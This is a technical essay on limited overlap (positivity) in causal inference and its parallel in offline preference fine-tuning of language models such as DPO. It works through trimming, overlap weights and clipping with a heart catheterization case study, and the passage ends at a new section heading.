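# Limited overlap in causal inference and in off-policy preference learning

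## Limited overlap and how it arises in preference data

Causal inference estimates the effect of a treatment, often from records of ordinary practice in which nobody assigned the treatment at random. Such records support a comparison only for people who had a real chance of receiving either treatment. If doctors nearly always give a certain kind of patient one drug, the records contain little evidence of how those patients would fare on another. Statisticians call this limited overlap. To deal with it, they drop the affected patients, give them less weight, cap the weights, ask a different question, predict the missing outcomes from a model, or report a range instead of a single number.

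Developers of language models face the same difficulty when they fine-tune a model on human preferences. Their data are pairs of responses written by an earlier model, each labelled with the response a person preferred. Training moves the new model toward the kind of response the labels favour, which the earlier model may rarely have written. Many of the remedies resemble the statistical ones, and some use the same formula. The important difference between remedies is whether they only stabilise an estimate or also change which model counts as best. If a remedy changes which model counts as best, more data would not bring training back to the original goal.

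### Two drugs, one of them missing until 2011

*Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* (Lefort, Sharmin and colleagues, 2022) compared two drugs for relapsing–remitting multiple sclerosis, natalizumab and fingolimod, using data on 5,148 patients from three registries. Doctors had chosen each patient's drug, so the two groups differed from the start. The researchers therefore estimated each patient's propensity score, which is the probability of receiving a treatment (here, natalizumab) given the patient's observed characteristics, including age, sex, duration of illness, disability level and relapses in the past year.

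Lefort and colleagues also had to choose an estimand, which is the quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the population over which it averages. Let $Y(1)$ be a patient's outcome on natalizumab and $Y(0)$ the same patient's outcome on fingolimod. One estimand is the average of $Y(1)-Y(0)$ over all the patients, and another is the average over only those who took natalizumab. Lefort and colleagues estimated both and got somewhat different answers, though the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The two averages can differ because a drug's advantage can vary from one kind of patient to the next.

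Overlap, which epidemiologists call positivity, is the condition that every kind of patient has a real chance of receiving each treatment of interest. This means the propensity score $e(x)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every set of characteristics $x$ in the population. In a registry study of natalizumab and fingolimod, natalizumab was available first. Patients had no chance of receiving fingolimod before 2011, and the main analysis excluded everyone who started treatment before then. A check that included those patients produced the most pronounced irregularities in the study, both in the results and in the propensity scores.

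A patient who started treatment in 2008 is a case of structural violation because the probability of receiving fingolimod was exactly zero. A larger registry would only add more such patients, all on natalizumab. If doctors after 2011 had given fingolimod to one in a hundred patients with very active disease, that would be a practical violation. The probability would be small but above zero, so a large enough registry would eventually include enough patients on fingolimod to compare the two drugs.

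An analyst cannot always tell from the data alone whether a violation is structural or practical. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, give a small table in which all 15 people with a certain combination of characteristics took the treatment. The table is consistent with a population where such people can never go untreated, and also with one where they go untreated with probability 0.01. Zivich and colleagues call the second case unlucky, but with that probability, all 15 people would be treated about 86 percent of the time. Only background knowledge can determine which type of violation it is, and the choice of remedy depends on the answer. More data or a statistical model may repair a practical violation. For a structural one, the analyst has to change the population or the estimand, accept bounds, or trust a model to extrapolate where no data could ever check it. Distinguishing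 the two types also takes some judgement. Doctors occasionally give penicillin by mistake to people with a known allergy, and Zivich and colleagues still count that case as structural.

### Why rare treatments break weighting

The standard way to use propensity scores is inverse probability weighting. With $A_i=1$ for treated patients and $A_i=0$ for the others, the estimate of the average effect is

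$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{A_iY_i}{e(X_i)}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(1-A_i)Y_i}{1-e(X_i)}.$$

Inverse propensity weighting weights each patient by the inverse of the probability that similar patients receive the same treatment. A patient whose treatment is given to one in four similar patients therefore gets a weight of 4, and one whose treatment is given to 1 in 100 gets a weight of 100.

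Suppose a hundred similar patients each have a treatment probability of 0.01. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them took the treatment, in which case the data contain no information about how they would do on it. There is another 37 percent chance that exactly one did, in which case that person's outcome represents all hundred, even if it was good or bad for reasons particular to that person. In the remaining cases two or more did, and the weights add up to at least 200, although the group has only 100 patients. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the study, but it is badly off in most single repetitions.

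No estimator can avoid this problem without further assumptions. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains that the lowest variance any regular estimator can reach contains the term $\mathrm{var}(Y(1)\mid X)/e(X)$, averaged over the population. Moving a patient's propensity from one half to one hundredth multiplies that patient's contribution to this term by fifty. Analysts therefore usually require strict overlap, meaning that $\eta\le e(X)\le 1-\eta$ for everyone, for some fixed $\eta>0$.

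Weighting removes bias only if the study has measured everything that influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, a condition called unconfoundedness. Measuring more covariates (patient characteristics) makes this condition more plausible. But each added covariate also helps predict who gets the treatment, which makes overlap harder to achieve, and there is no overlap if the covariates predict treatment perfectly.

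D'Amour and colleagues quantify this tension. Suppose that half the patients took the treatment, each patient had at least a 10 percent chance of either option, and the covariates are independent of one another. Then the gap between the treated and untreated means, measured in standard deviations and averaged over the covariates, is at most about 2.67 divided by the square root of the number of covariates. This limit is 0.84 with ten covariates, which is hardly a restriction, but 0.08 with a thousand, so assuming strict overlap in such a large set is close to assuming a randomized trial. The bound is much less restrictive when a few underlying factors drive nearly all the covariates, and strict overlap is also easier to accept if only a handful of covariates influence the treatment.

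A related result uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, taken over draws from the first distribution. The KL divergence between treated and untreated patients is a sum with one term per covariate, each measuring what that covariate adds to the ones before it. Strict overlap caps this sum, regardless of the number of covariates. For $\eta=0.01$ and equal groups, the cap is about 4.5, so the terms for a thousand covariates can average at most 0.0045.

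Dropping patients with propensities near 0 or 1 can discard most of the sample in this setting. If a classifier could tell treated from untreated patients 99 percent of the time, an analyst who kept only patients with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 would retain at most a tenth of the sample. The effect among those patients is generally a different estimand from the effect among all patients.

### Prompts, responses and three policies

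In fine-tuning, the prompt $x$ corresponds to the covariates, the response $y$ to the treatment and the preference label to the outcome. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make the usual simplification of treating a whole response as a single action. The correspondence is imperfect because a label compares two responses, so each record involves two treatments. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat the prompt and both responses together as the treatment.

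A policy, in this literature, is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses given a prompt; a language model is one. Three policies need separate names:

- The data policy $\mu$ is the distribution over responses that produced the preference data. Many authors call it the behaviour policy.
- The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model from which fine-tuning starts and to which a penalty ties it.
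- The target policy $\pi$ is the one under training or evaluation.

The data policy corresponds to the doctors, and $\mu(y\mid x)$ is the propensity score of a response. The importance weight $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ is the target policy's probability of a response divided by the data policy's. Coverage describes how well the data policy spans the responses that another policy would give. Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest importance weight over all prompts and responses.

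*Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process*, a paper on causal survival analysis, states the overlap condition in a general form, requiring that any treatment that can occur under the regime of interest was also possible in the observed data. The condition applies directly to text, where only the responses that the target policy can produce need to have been possible in the preference data. If the target policy never writes in Latin, for example, the data don't need to include any Latin.

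Papers often assume that the data policy and the reference policy are the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a procedure that samples both responses from the reference policy, and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) makes the same assumption. In practice the two policies can differ, because developers like to reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues narrow the gap by first training a stand-in reference policy on the preferred responses. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes another gap, between the data policy and the model in training. With a fixed dataset, training uses responses that the current model is unlikely to generate. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy keeps the target policy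 close to the data only if the reference policy is itself close to the data.

### From preference labels to a training loss

The Bradley–Terry model links labels to rewards. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give each response an even chance of winning. A lead of one point wins about 73 percent of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to every reward at a prompt changes nothing, so preferences can reveal differences in reward and never absolute levels.

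Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy, at a price $\beta$. This objective has an exact solution:

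$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under the best policy, the probability of each response is its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference policy therefore also has zero probability under the best policy, whatever its reward.

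The older way to reach this solution is to fit a reward model to the labels and then maximize its output by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on the preference pairs with a single loss and no separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The troublesome $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, is the same for both members of a pair and cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is the loss

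$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right],$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, by more than it raises the rejected one. The data policy appears nowhere in the formula. It enters only through the average, by determining which pairs the dataset contains and therefore which responses the loss compares directly.

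### Where text differs from medicine

A medical analyst has to estimate propensity scores and may get them wrong. A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, so anyone with access to the data policy can often calculate the probability of a response exactly. This removes the error from estimating propensity scores, but *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (Ma, Huang and Namkoong, 2025) assumes known propensity scores throughout and finds that standard estimators still fail when overlap is poor. The exact calculation is also impossible for a public dataset released without the model or its sampling settings. In principle, a language model gives every string some probability, which would make all overlap violations practical ones, but many systems discard unlikely tokens when they sample, which gives some responses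 a probability of exactly zero. Even when the probability is not zero, a value like $10^{-50}$ is no better than zero for a dataset of any realistic size.

Response probabilities are also products, with one factor per token. If the target policy gives each token a probability just 1 percent higher than the data policy does, the importance weight of a 1,000-token response is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If each token is 1 percent less likely, the weight is about 1 in 23,000. Two models with nearly identical token probabilities can therefore have almost no overlap in whole responses. A milder version of this problem occurs in medical studies where patients may change treatment at every visit, because the weights multiply over visits. In simulations of such studies, Spreafico (2025), in *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models*, found that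 even minor near-violations could destabilize the estimates substantially, and that aggressive capping of the weights made matters worse. The calculation by D'Amour and colleagues also applies to responses, although the many dimensions are now tokens in the treatment rather than covariates of the patient. If no importance weight may exceed 100, the KL divergence from the data policy to the target policy is at most 4.6, or an average of 0.0046 per token over 1,000 tokens.

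Probably the most harmful difference is that optimization chooses the target policy. Researchers running a drug study choose the comparison in advance, and chance errors may favour either drug. Training searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward, and those estimates are least accurate where the data are thinnest. Suppose fifty rare responses are each as good as the common one, and each is compared with it three times. About six will win all three comparisons by chance, and a search for the best response will pick one of those six rather than one of the six or so that lost all three. *OPRIDE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from preferences, describes the general risk that a learned policy may move away from the data distribution and produce large extrapolation errors. A dataset that covers the starting model well may therefore cover the trained model badly, and nobody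 can check this before training because the trained model does not yet exist.

### One prompt, three responses

A toy case small enough to solve by hand shows most of this. It has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. The data policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response, C, is rare in the data. For simplicity, the reference policy is the same as the data policy.

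| Response | Data-policy probability | True reward | KL-penalized optimum, β = 1 | KL-penalized optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.448 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.999 |

The data policy earns an expected reward of 0.31. A policy that always answers C would earn 2, but its importance weight on C is 100, the same as for the patient who was treated despite a 1 in 100 chance of treatment. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, only about six compare C with B. C should win 73 percent of such comparisons, but there is a one-in-five chance that it wins at most half of the six. In a dataset of 100 pairs, there is a 13 percent chance that C never appears. These problems come from a practical violation of overlap, and more data would fix them. If the data policy's probability of C were exactly zero, no amount of data would show that C is the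 best answer.

The population optimum is the policy that a method would return if it had unlimited data of the kind it uses. A remedy changes the objective if it moves the population optimum. With unlimited data from this data policy, plain reward maximization returns "always C". Discarding every response with a probability below 0.05 makes the estimates much steadier, but it changes the objective because the population optimum becomes "always B". If the developer instead caps the importance weights at a level that rises with the size of the dataset and eventually passes 100, the cap biases the estimate in a small dataset but has no effect in the limit, so the optimum is still "always C".

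With many prompts, the conclusion can also depend on the policy class, the set of policies training can choose from. A well-specified class includes a policy that gives the best response to every prompt. Reweighting the prompts then doesn't change the best response to any of them, as long as every prompt keeps a positive weight. If the model is too limited to do well on every prompt, training has to trade performance on some prompts for performance on others, and the weights affect which policy it selects.

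The test requires a stated objective, which in fine-tuning could be expected reward or KL-penalized reward. If the objective is expected reward, the right answer in the example is "always C", but a KL penalty with $\beta=1$ moves the optimum to a mixture that gives C less than 5 percent of the time. Lowering $\beta$ makes C more likely, and C becomes more likely than B once $\beta$ drops below about 0.30. If the objective is KL-penalized reward, the mixture is the right answer. "Always C" then scores $2-\log 100\approx-2.6$ at $\beta=1$, far below the reference policy's 0.31, so a remedy that returned it would be wrong.

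Published work supports both readings. Rafailov and colleagues use the penalty both to keep the model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and to preserve variety in the model's responses. The first purpose is a remedy for limited overlap, and a perfect reward model would make it unnecessary. The second would remain however much data there was, because variety is a goal in itself. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) favours the penalized objective and treats its solution as the distribution to learn, on the grounds that simply maximizing reward may hide undesirable behaviour such as a collapse in the variety of responses. A developer who wants the penalty only for its first purpose should regard the distance between the mixture and "always C" as a shortfall caused by poor data.

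## Trimming, overlap weights and clipping in a study of heart catheterization

In right heart catheterization, doctors pass a thin tube into a critically ill patient's heart to measure how well the heart is working. The readings help guide treatment, but the procedure can cause serious complications. In 1996 Alfred Connors and colleagues published a study of 5,735 adults admitted to intensive care at five American medical centres, of whom 2,184 had the procedure within 24 hours of admission. After matching similar patients, they found that those with a catheter were less likely to be alive 30 days later, whereas many doctors had believed that the procedure improved survival. Statisticians have since reanalysed the data many times, often to test remedies for limited overlap, so the remedies can be compared on the same patients.

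Overlap is poor because doctors chose whom to catheterize, and they tended to choose the sickest. In *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) estimate the propensity score from 72 covariates, drawn from variables that a panel of experts thought might affect the decision. Most of the catheterized patients have a score above one half, and most of the others have one below it. Overlap is worst at low scores. In *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, Dorn (2026) estimates scores below 0.1 for 16.3 percent of the patients and above 0.9 for only 1.8 percent. All the analyses below treat these as practical violations of overlap. They also assume that the 72 covariates are enough for unconfoundedness, an assumption that no remedy for limited overlap can test.

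### Dropping patients with extreme propensities

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006), in *Moving the Goalposts*, asked which part of a sample gives the most precise estimate of a treatment effect. Suppose that outcomes are equally noisy for everyone, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the analyst keeps only patients in a set $A$, which makes up a share $q(A)$ of the population, the best achievable variance in a sample of $n$ patients is approximately

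$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,q(A)}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{e(X)\,(1-e(X))}\;\Big|\;X\in A\right].$$

Dropping patients shrinks $q(A)$, which raises the variance. But if the dropped patients had extreme propensities, the average in the second factor falls. The quantity inside that average is 4 for a patient with a propensity of one half, 11 at a propensity of 0.1, and 101 at 0.01.

The best set balances the two effects. Write $C$ for the total cost of the patients in the set, so that the variance is proportional to $C/q^2$. Adding a small share $\delta$ of patients who each cost $k$ changes this to $(C+k\delta)/(q+\delta)^2$, which is an improvement only if $k$ is less than $2C/q$, or twice the average cost of the patients already included. The best set therefore contains everyone with a propensity between $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, where a patient exactly at the cutoff costs twice the average:

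$$\frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}=2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{e(X)(1-e(X))}\;\Big|\;\alpha\le e(X)\le 1-\alpha\right].$$

The best cutoff differs between datasets, but a fixed cutoff of 0.1 usually works almost as well. Crump and colleagues tried a wide range of propensity distributions, and the fixed cutoff never gave a variance more than 4 percent above the variance from the best cutoff. This is why researchers commonly drop everyone with an estimated propensity outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule doesn't use outcomes, so researchers who follow it cannot pick the sample that gives the result they want.

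The price, which the title of the paper concedes, is a change of estimand.

### Overlap weights

Under the 0.1 rule, a patient with a propensity of 0.101 counts in full and one with 0.099 does not count at all. Li and colleagues start from a more general description in which a function $h(x)$, now usually called a tilting function, sets how much each kind of patient counts. The estimand is then

$$\tau_h=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h(X)\,\tau(X)]}{\mathbb{E}[h(X)]},$$

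where $\tau(x)$ is the average effect among patients with characteristics $x$. Choosing $h(x)=1$ gives the average over everyone, and $h(x)=e(x)$ gives the average over those who received the treatment.

Treated patients with characteristics $x$ appear in the data in proportion to $e(x)$, so a weight of $h(x)/e(x)$ makes them count in proportion to $h(x)$. Untreated patients need a weight of $h(x)/(1-e(x))$ for the same reason. Both groups then resemble the same weighted population, so the analyst can compare their average outcomes.

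With equal noise, the large-sample variance of this comparison, apart from the variation due to which patients happen to be in the sample, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[h(X)^2/\{e(X)(1-e(X))\}\right]}{\mathbb{E}[h(X)]^2}.$$

To find the $h$ that makes it smallest, write $h$ as the product of $h/\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ and $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h]^2\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h^2}{e(1-e)}\right]\mathbb{E}[e(1-e)],$$

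with equality exactly when $h$ is proportional to $e(1-e)$. The variance can therefore never fall below $\sigma^2/(n\,\mathbb{E}[e(X)(1-e(X))])$, and $h(x)=e(x)(1-e(x))$ reaches that limit. A more intuitive route leads to the same place. The effect among patients of one kind has an estimation variance proportional to $1/\{e(1-e)\}$, and the most precise way to average independent estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance.

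Substituting this $h$ into the general formulas gives a treated patient the weight $1-e(x)$ and an untreated patient the weight $e(x)$. Each patient is thus weighted by the probability of receiving the other treatment. The weights cannot exceed 1, so no single patient can dominate the estimate.

Crump and colleagues had derived the same function ten years earlier, as the best choice when patients can be given fractional weights. They also showed that when the noise is unequal, the best function is the inverse of $\sigma_1^2(x)/e(x)+\sigma_0^2(x)/(1-e(x))$, where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the outcome variances with and without treatment. Survival has unequal noise because a yes-or-no outcome varies most when its probability is one half. Overlap weights are therefore only approximately optimal for the catheterization data.

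Overlap weights also balance covariate means exactly when the analyst estimates propensities $\hat e_i$ by ordinary logistic regression. The fitted propensities satisfy $\sum_i x_i(A_i-\hat e_i)=0$ for every covariate in the model, where $A_i$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest. Rearranging gives $\sum_i x_iA_i(1-\hat e_i)=\sum_i x_i(1-A_i)\hat e_i$, so the two groups have equal weighted sums of each covariate. The same equation for the constant term, $x_i=1$, shows that their total weights are equal, so their weighted means are equal too. In the catheterization data, overlap weights exactly balance the means of all 72 covariates, while inverse probability weights do not.

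### The population behind each remedy

Clipping keeps every patient and caps the weights. If the cap treats any propensity below $\alpha$ as though it were $\alpha$, a treated patient with propensity $e<\alpha$ gets the weight $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/e$, and so counts for only a fraction $e/\alpha$ of the usual amount. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, list the tilting function that this implies, alongside those for trimming and overlap weights:

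$$h(x)=\begin{cases}e(x)/\alpha & \text{if } e(x)\le\alpha,\\ 1 & \text{if } \alpha<e(x)<1-\alpha,\\ (1-e(x))/\alpha & \text{if } e(x)\ge 1-\alpha.\end{cases}$$

The last line of their table has $1-\alpha$ as the denominator. This must be a mistake, because with $\alpha=0.1$ the function would drop from 1 to 0.11 at a propensity of 0.9, and capped weights have no such jump.

An invented example shows how much the choice of $h$ can matter. Half the patients have a 50 percent chance of catheterization, and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The procedure raises mortality by 4 percentage points in the first group and lowers it by 10 points in the second.

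| Remedy | Tilting function | Share of weight on the 5 percent group | Average change in mortality (points) | Variance, in units of σ²/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% | −3.0 | 12.5 |
| Clipping at 0.1 | e/0.1 below 0.1, (1−e)/0.1 above 0.9, otherwise 1 | 33% | −0.7 | 8.2 |
| Overlap weights | e(1−e) | 16% | +1.8 | 6.7 |
| Trimming at 0.1 | 1 from 0.1 to 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0% | +4.0 | 8.0 |

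Every remedy reduces the variance, but two of them change the estimated average effect of the procedure from saving lives to increasing deaths. Each of the four answers is correct for its own population. A doctor who could catheterize only the half of patients who benefit would not need to choose between them.

The row for clipping assumes that the analyst applies $h$ to both groups of patients, which ordinary clipping does not do. At a propensity of 0.05, ordinary clipping halves the weights of treated patients but leaves those of untreated patients almost unchanged, so the two averages describe different populations. Suppose the procedure had no effect on anyone, and mortality were 40 percent in the first half and 20 percent in the second. With weights scaled to sum to one in each group, average mortality would be 33.3 percent for treated patients and 30 percent for untreated patients,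 so the procedure would appear to raise mortality by 3.3 percentage points.

Liu and colleagues say that trimming changes the target population, while clipping preserves it but adds some bias. This is a fair description of what the analyst intends, but with a fixed threshold, both estimates converge to something other than the average effect over the whole population. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2024) more usefully splits the gap between an estimate and the original target into statistical bias (the estimator's average error for its own estimand) and estimand mismatch (the difference between that estimand and the original one). Trimming and overlap weights introduce mismatch to reduce bias and variance, while ordinary clipping adds a bias of its own.

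### What the remedies give for the catheterization patients

The table shows eight estimates of the increase in 30-day mortality, each from a different method. The first six rows come from Li and colleagues, who took the trimmed and matched figures from earlier papers. The last two come from Dorn. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors.

| Method | Increase in mortality (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
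|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 7.4 | 1.3 | 4.9 to 9.9 |
| Inverse probability weights, all patients | 5.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 to 10.8 |
| Weights for the effect on catheterized patients | 5.8 | 2.7 | 0.6 to 11.0 |
| Trimming at 0.1 (4,728 patients) | 5.9 | 1.4 | 3.1 to 8.7 |
| Overlap weights | 6.5 | 1.3 | 4.0 to 9.1 |
| Optimal matching (1,563 pairs) | 6.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 to 9.8 |
| Doubly robust, trimming at 0.1 | 5.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 to 9.1 |
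| Doubly robust, adaptive clipping | 6.1 | 1.8 | 2.6 to 9.6 |

All eight estimates indicate harm, and the adjusted ones differ by at most one percentage point. The standard errors differ much more. By these figures, inverse probability weighting would need about three and a half times as many patients to match the precision of overlap weights.

That comparison may overstate how much the remedies help. Armstrong and Kolesár (2018), in *A Simple Adjustment for Bandwidth Snooping*, also weighted by a logistic propensity score and computed standard errors by resampling the patients, but their untrimmed interval is much narrower, from 2.7 to 9.2 points. Trimming at 0.1 shortens it only slightly, to between 3.1 and 8.7. They were mainly concerned that a researcher might try several cutoffs and report the most attractive one. Allowing for a search over all cutoffs from 0 to 0.1 widens the untrimmed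 interval to 1.8 to 10.0 and the trimmed one to 2.4 to 9.4. Both still exclude zero, so the finding of harm holds for any cutoff in that range.

Dorn tested the effect of restoring the patients whom the trimming rule excludes, who make up 18 percent of the sample. Dorn's method uses a doubly robust estimator, which first predicts each patient's outcome from a model and then uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors. Capping a weight therefore does little harm if the prediction is good. The method capped treated patients' weights at the value for a propensity of 0.068 and untreated patients' weights at the value for 0.91, which affected 10.5 and 1.4 percent of patients respectively. Restoring the excluded patients raised the estimate from 5.8 to 6.1 points and the standard error from 1.7 to 1.8.

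### Why the estimates agree

Dropping patients changes the average effect by the share dropped multiplied by the difference in effect between the dropped patients and the rest. Dorn's estimates imply 7.4 points of harm among the dropped patients and 5.8 among the others. With 18 percent of patients dropped, the average changes by 0.3 points. The remedies give similar results here because the estimated effects are similar in the two groups and the dropped share is modest.

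The data do not establish that the effects are similar. The standard error on the 7.4 is 6.4, so the effect among the dropped patients could plausibly be anything from 5 points of benefit to 20 points of harm. The range is wide because of the same shortage of evidence that led analysts to drop these patients. Barnard and colleagues fitted a series of regression models to the whole sample and found little variation in the effect, which is reassuring but again depends on models where the data are sparse. Analysts who don't want to rely on a model can compute bounds on the effect, as some have for these patients.

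Barnard and colleagues also suggest that the small disagreements may come from statistical bias rather than from the change of population. Their own estimates run from 5.6 points with inverse probability weights to 6.5 with overlap weights. An earlier analysis that combined weighting with outcome models found between 5.9 and 6.7 points when the models were reasonably rich. They take this as a sign that the overlap-weighted estimate may be closer to the true average over everyone than the inverse probability weighted estimate, which targets that average but is more biased in this sample. If effects barely vary, changing the estimand barely changes the quantity being estimated and can reduce the total error.

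The choice of method matters more in other datasets. Li and colleagues compared health spending between white and Hispanic Americans with similar characteristics. This comparison is descriptive, but the weighting works in the same way. The difference was \$699 with inverse probability weights and \$1,264 with overlap weights. Discarding people with extreme propensities gave \$611 with a cutoff of 0.01, \$1,326 with 0.05 and \$1,171 with 0.1. In the comparison between white and Asian Americans, inverse probability weighting gave one woman with an exceptionally high body mass index a third of the total weight of all 1,446 Asian respondents. The difference was \$2,253 with inverse probability weights and \$1,274 with overlap weights.

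Crump and colleagues analysed data from a job-training programme, comparing 185 trainees who had earned about \$1,500 on average the year before with 2,490 people from a national survey who had earned about \$19,000. The variance-minimizing rule kept 312 of the 2,675 people. Estimates for the different populations varied widely and differed in sign, although Crump and colleagues caution that the standard errors were large enough for all of them to support the same conclusions. Neither example proves that the underlying effects differ, since noise could account for some of the spread. But they show that an analyst cannot expect the catheterization result to hold in other studies, and should report more than one estimand, as Crump and colleagues recommend.

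### Fixed thresholds and shrinking ones

A fixed cutoff of 0.1 excludes the same kinds of patients whatever the sample size. More data make the estimate more precise for the trimmed population, but if the question is about all patients, they don't remove the error that trimming introduces. Overlap weights have the same problem even without a cutoff, because $e(x)(1-e(x))$ doesn't depend on the sample size.

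Alternatively, the threshold can fall toward zero as the sample grows, so that it affects fewer and fewer patients and the estimand returns to the average over everyone. If the threshold falls too fast, extreme weights make the estimate erratic again. If it falls too slowly, the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error, and confidence intervals miss the truth. Dorn sets the threshold where a rough bound on the bias equals the standard error, using only the propensities and the treatments received. With the milder kinds of weak overlap, this threshold falls with the fourth root of the sample size, so sixteen times as many patients would halve it.

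Dorn's simulations show the difference. The target was the average outcome under treatment, and about 16 percent of the simulated population had a propensity below 0.1, much as in the catheterization data. Both methods in the table used the doubly robust estimator, and the last two columns show how often a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true average.

| Sample size | Shrinking threshold | Coverage with fixed trimming at 0.1 | Coverage with shrinking clipping |
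|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 66% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 2% | 94% |
| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0% | 95% |

Fixed trimming gets worse with more data because its confidence intervals narrow around the wrong value. The shrinking threshold worked better and raised the spread of the estimates by less than 10 percent. Its success also depends on the outcome model. When Dorn clipped the weights with a shrinking threshold but left out the outcome model's predictions, the bias fell too slowly as the sample grew, and coverage was only 85 percent at the largest sample size. With much weaker overlap, where about 40 percent of the population had a propensity below 0.1, even the full method's intervals covered the true value only 87 percent of the time with 100,000 observations.

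Liu and colleagues point out that these methods fail when the overlap violation is structural. Lowering the threshold then returns patients to the analysis without adding any evidence about them, so a fixed change of population is an advantage.

### Is the overlap population worth studying?

Crump and colleagues regard the change of population as a concession. They write that they have no intrinsic interest in the group their method selects, and that such an interest would generally be hard to justify. They defend the method by arguing that a precise answer about some patients can show whether a treatment harms anyone at all, and that randomized trials also accept unrepresentative volunteers to get a clean comparison. They would report the trimmed estimate alongside the one for the full population.

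Li and colleagues think the result matters more than this suggests. The patients with the largest overlap weights are those whom doctors might reasonably have treated either way. Research on them may be the most useful, because medical opinion about them is divided and new evidence is most likely to change their treatment. The average effect over everyone describes switching the entire population from one treatment to the other, which no hospital would consider when a treatment is known to harm certain patients. That average also may not describe a natural population, since many datasets include whoever happened to be available.

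Barnard and colleagues doubt that a propensity near one half always indicates medical uncertainty. Hospitals do not always allocate treatments fairly, and a patient's chance of being treated may depend on race or other demographic characteristics. A group of patients can then have a propensity of one half because half of them lacked access to a treatment that all of them needed. Barnard and colleagues add that the overlap population is hard to describe to anyone who wants to know whether a result applies to a particular patient.

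Li and colleagues make a fairly strong case for overlap weights in the catheterization study, because doctors did disagree about the procedure and the practical question was whether to use it in doubtful cases. But their argument rests on facts about these doctors and would have to be made again for each new dataset. The overlap population also depends on the analyst's choices and on past practice. Each added covariate that predicts treatment shifts weight to the patients whose treatment is still uncertain. If the five hospitals had catheterized more freely, the same patients would have received different weights, and the estimand would have changed even if the procedure's effect on each patient stayed the same. Overlap weights would have the same property in preference data, where the model that generated the responses takes the place of the doctors. Which new policy counts as best could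 then depend on which old policy supplied the data.

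## Direct preference optimization when responses are missing from the data

The DPO loss does not include the data policy, so developers can train on responses that another model wrote. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts this as an advantage. It works if the other model had a real chance of writing every response that matters, but the loss does not limit how often the trained model gives responses that could never have entered the data.

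### What the loss leaves open

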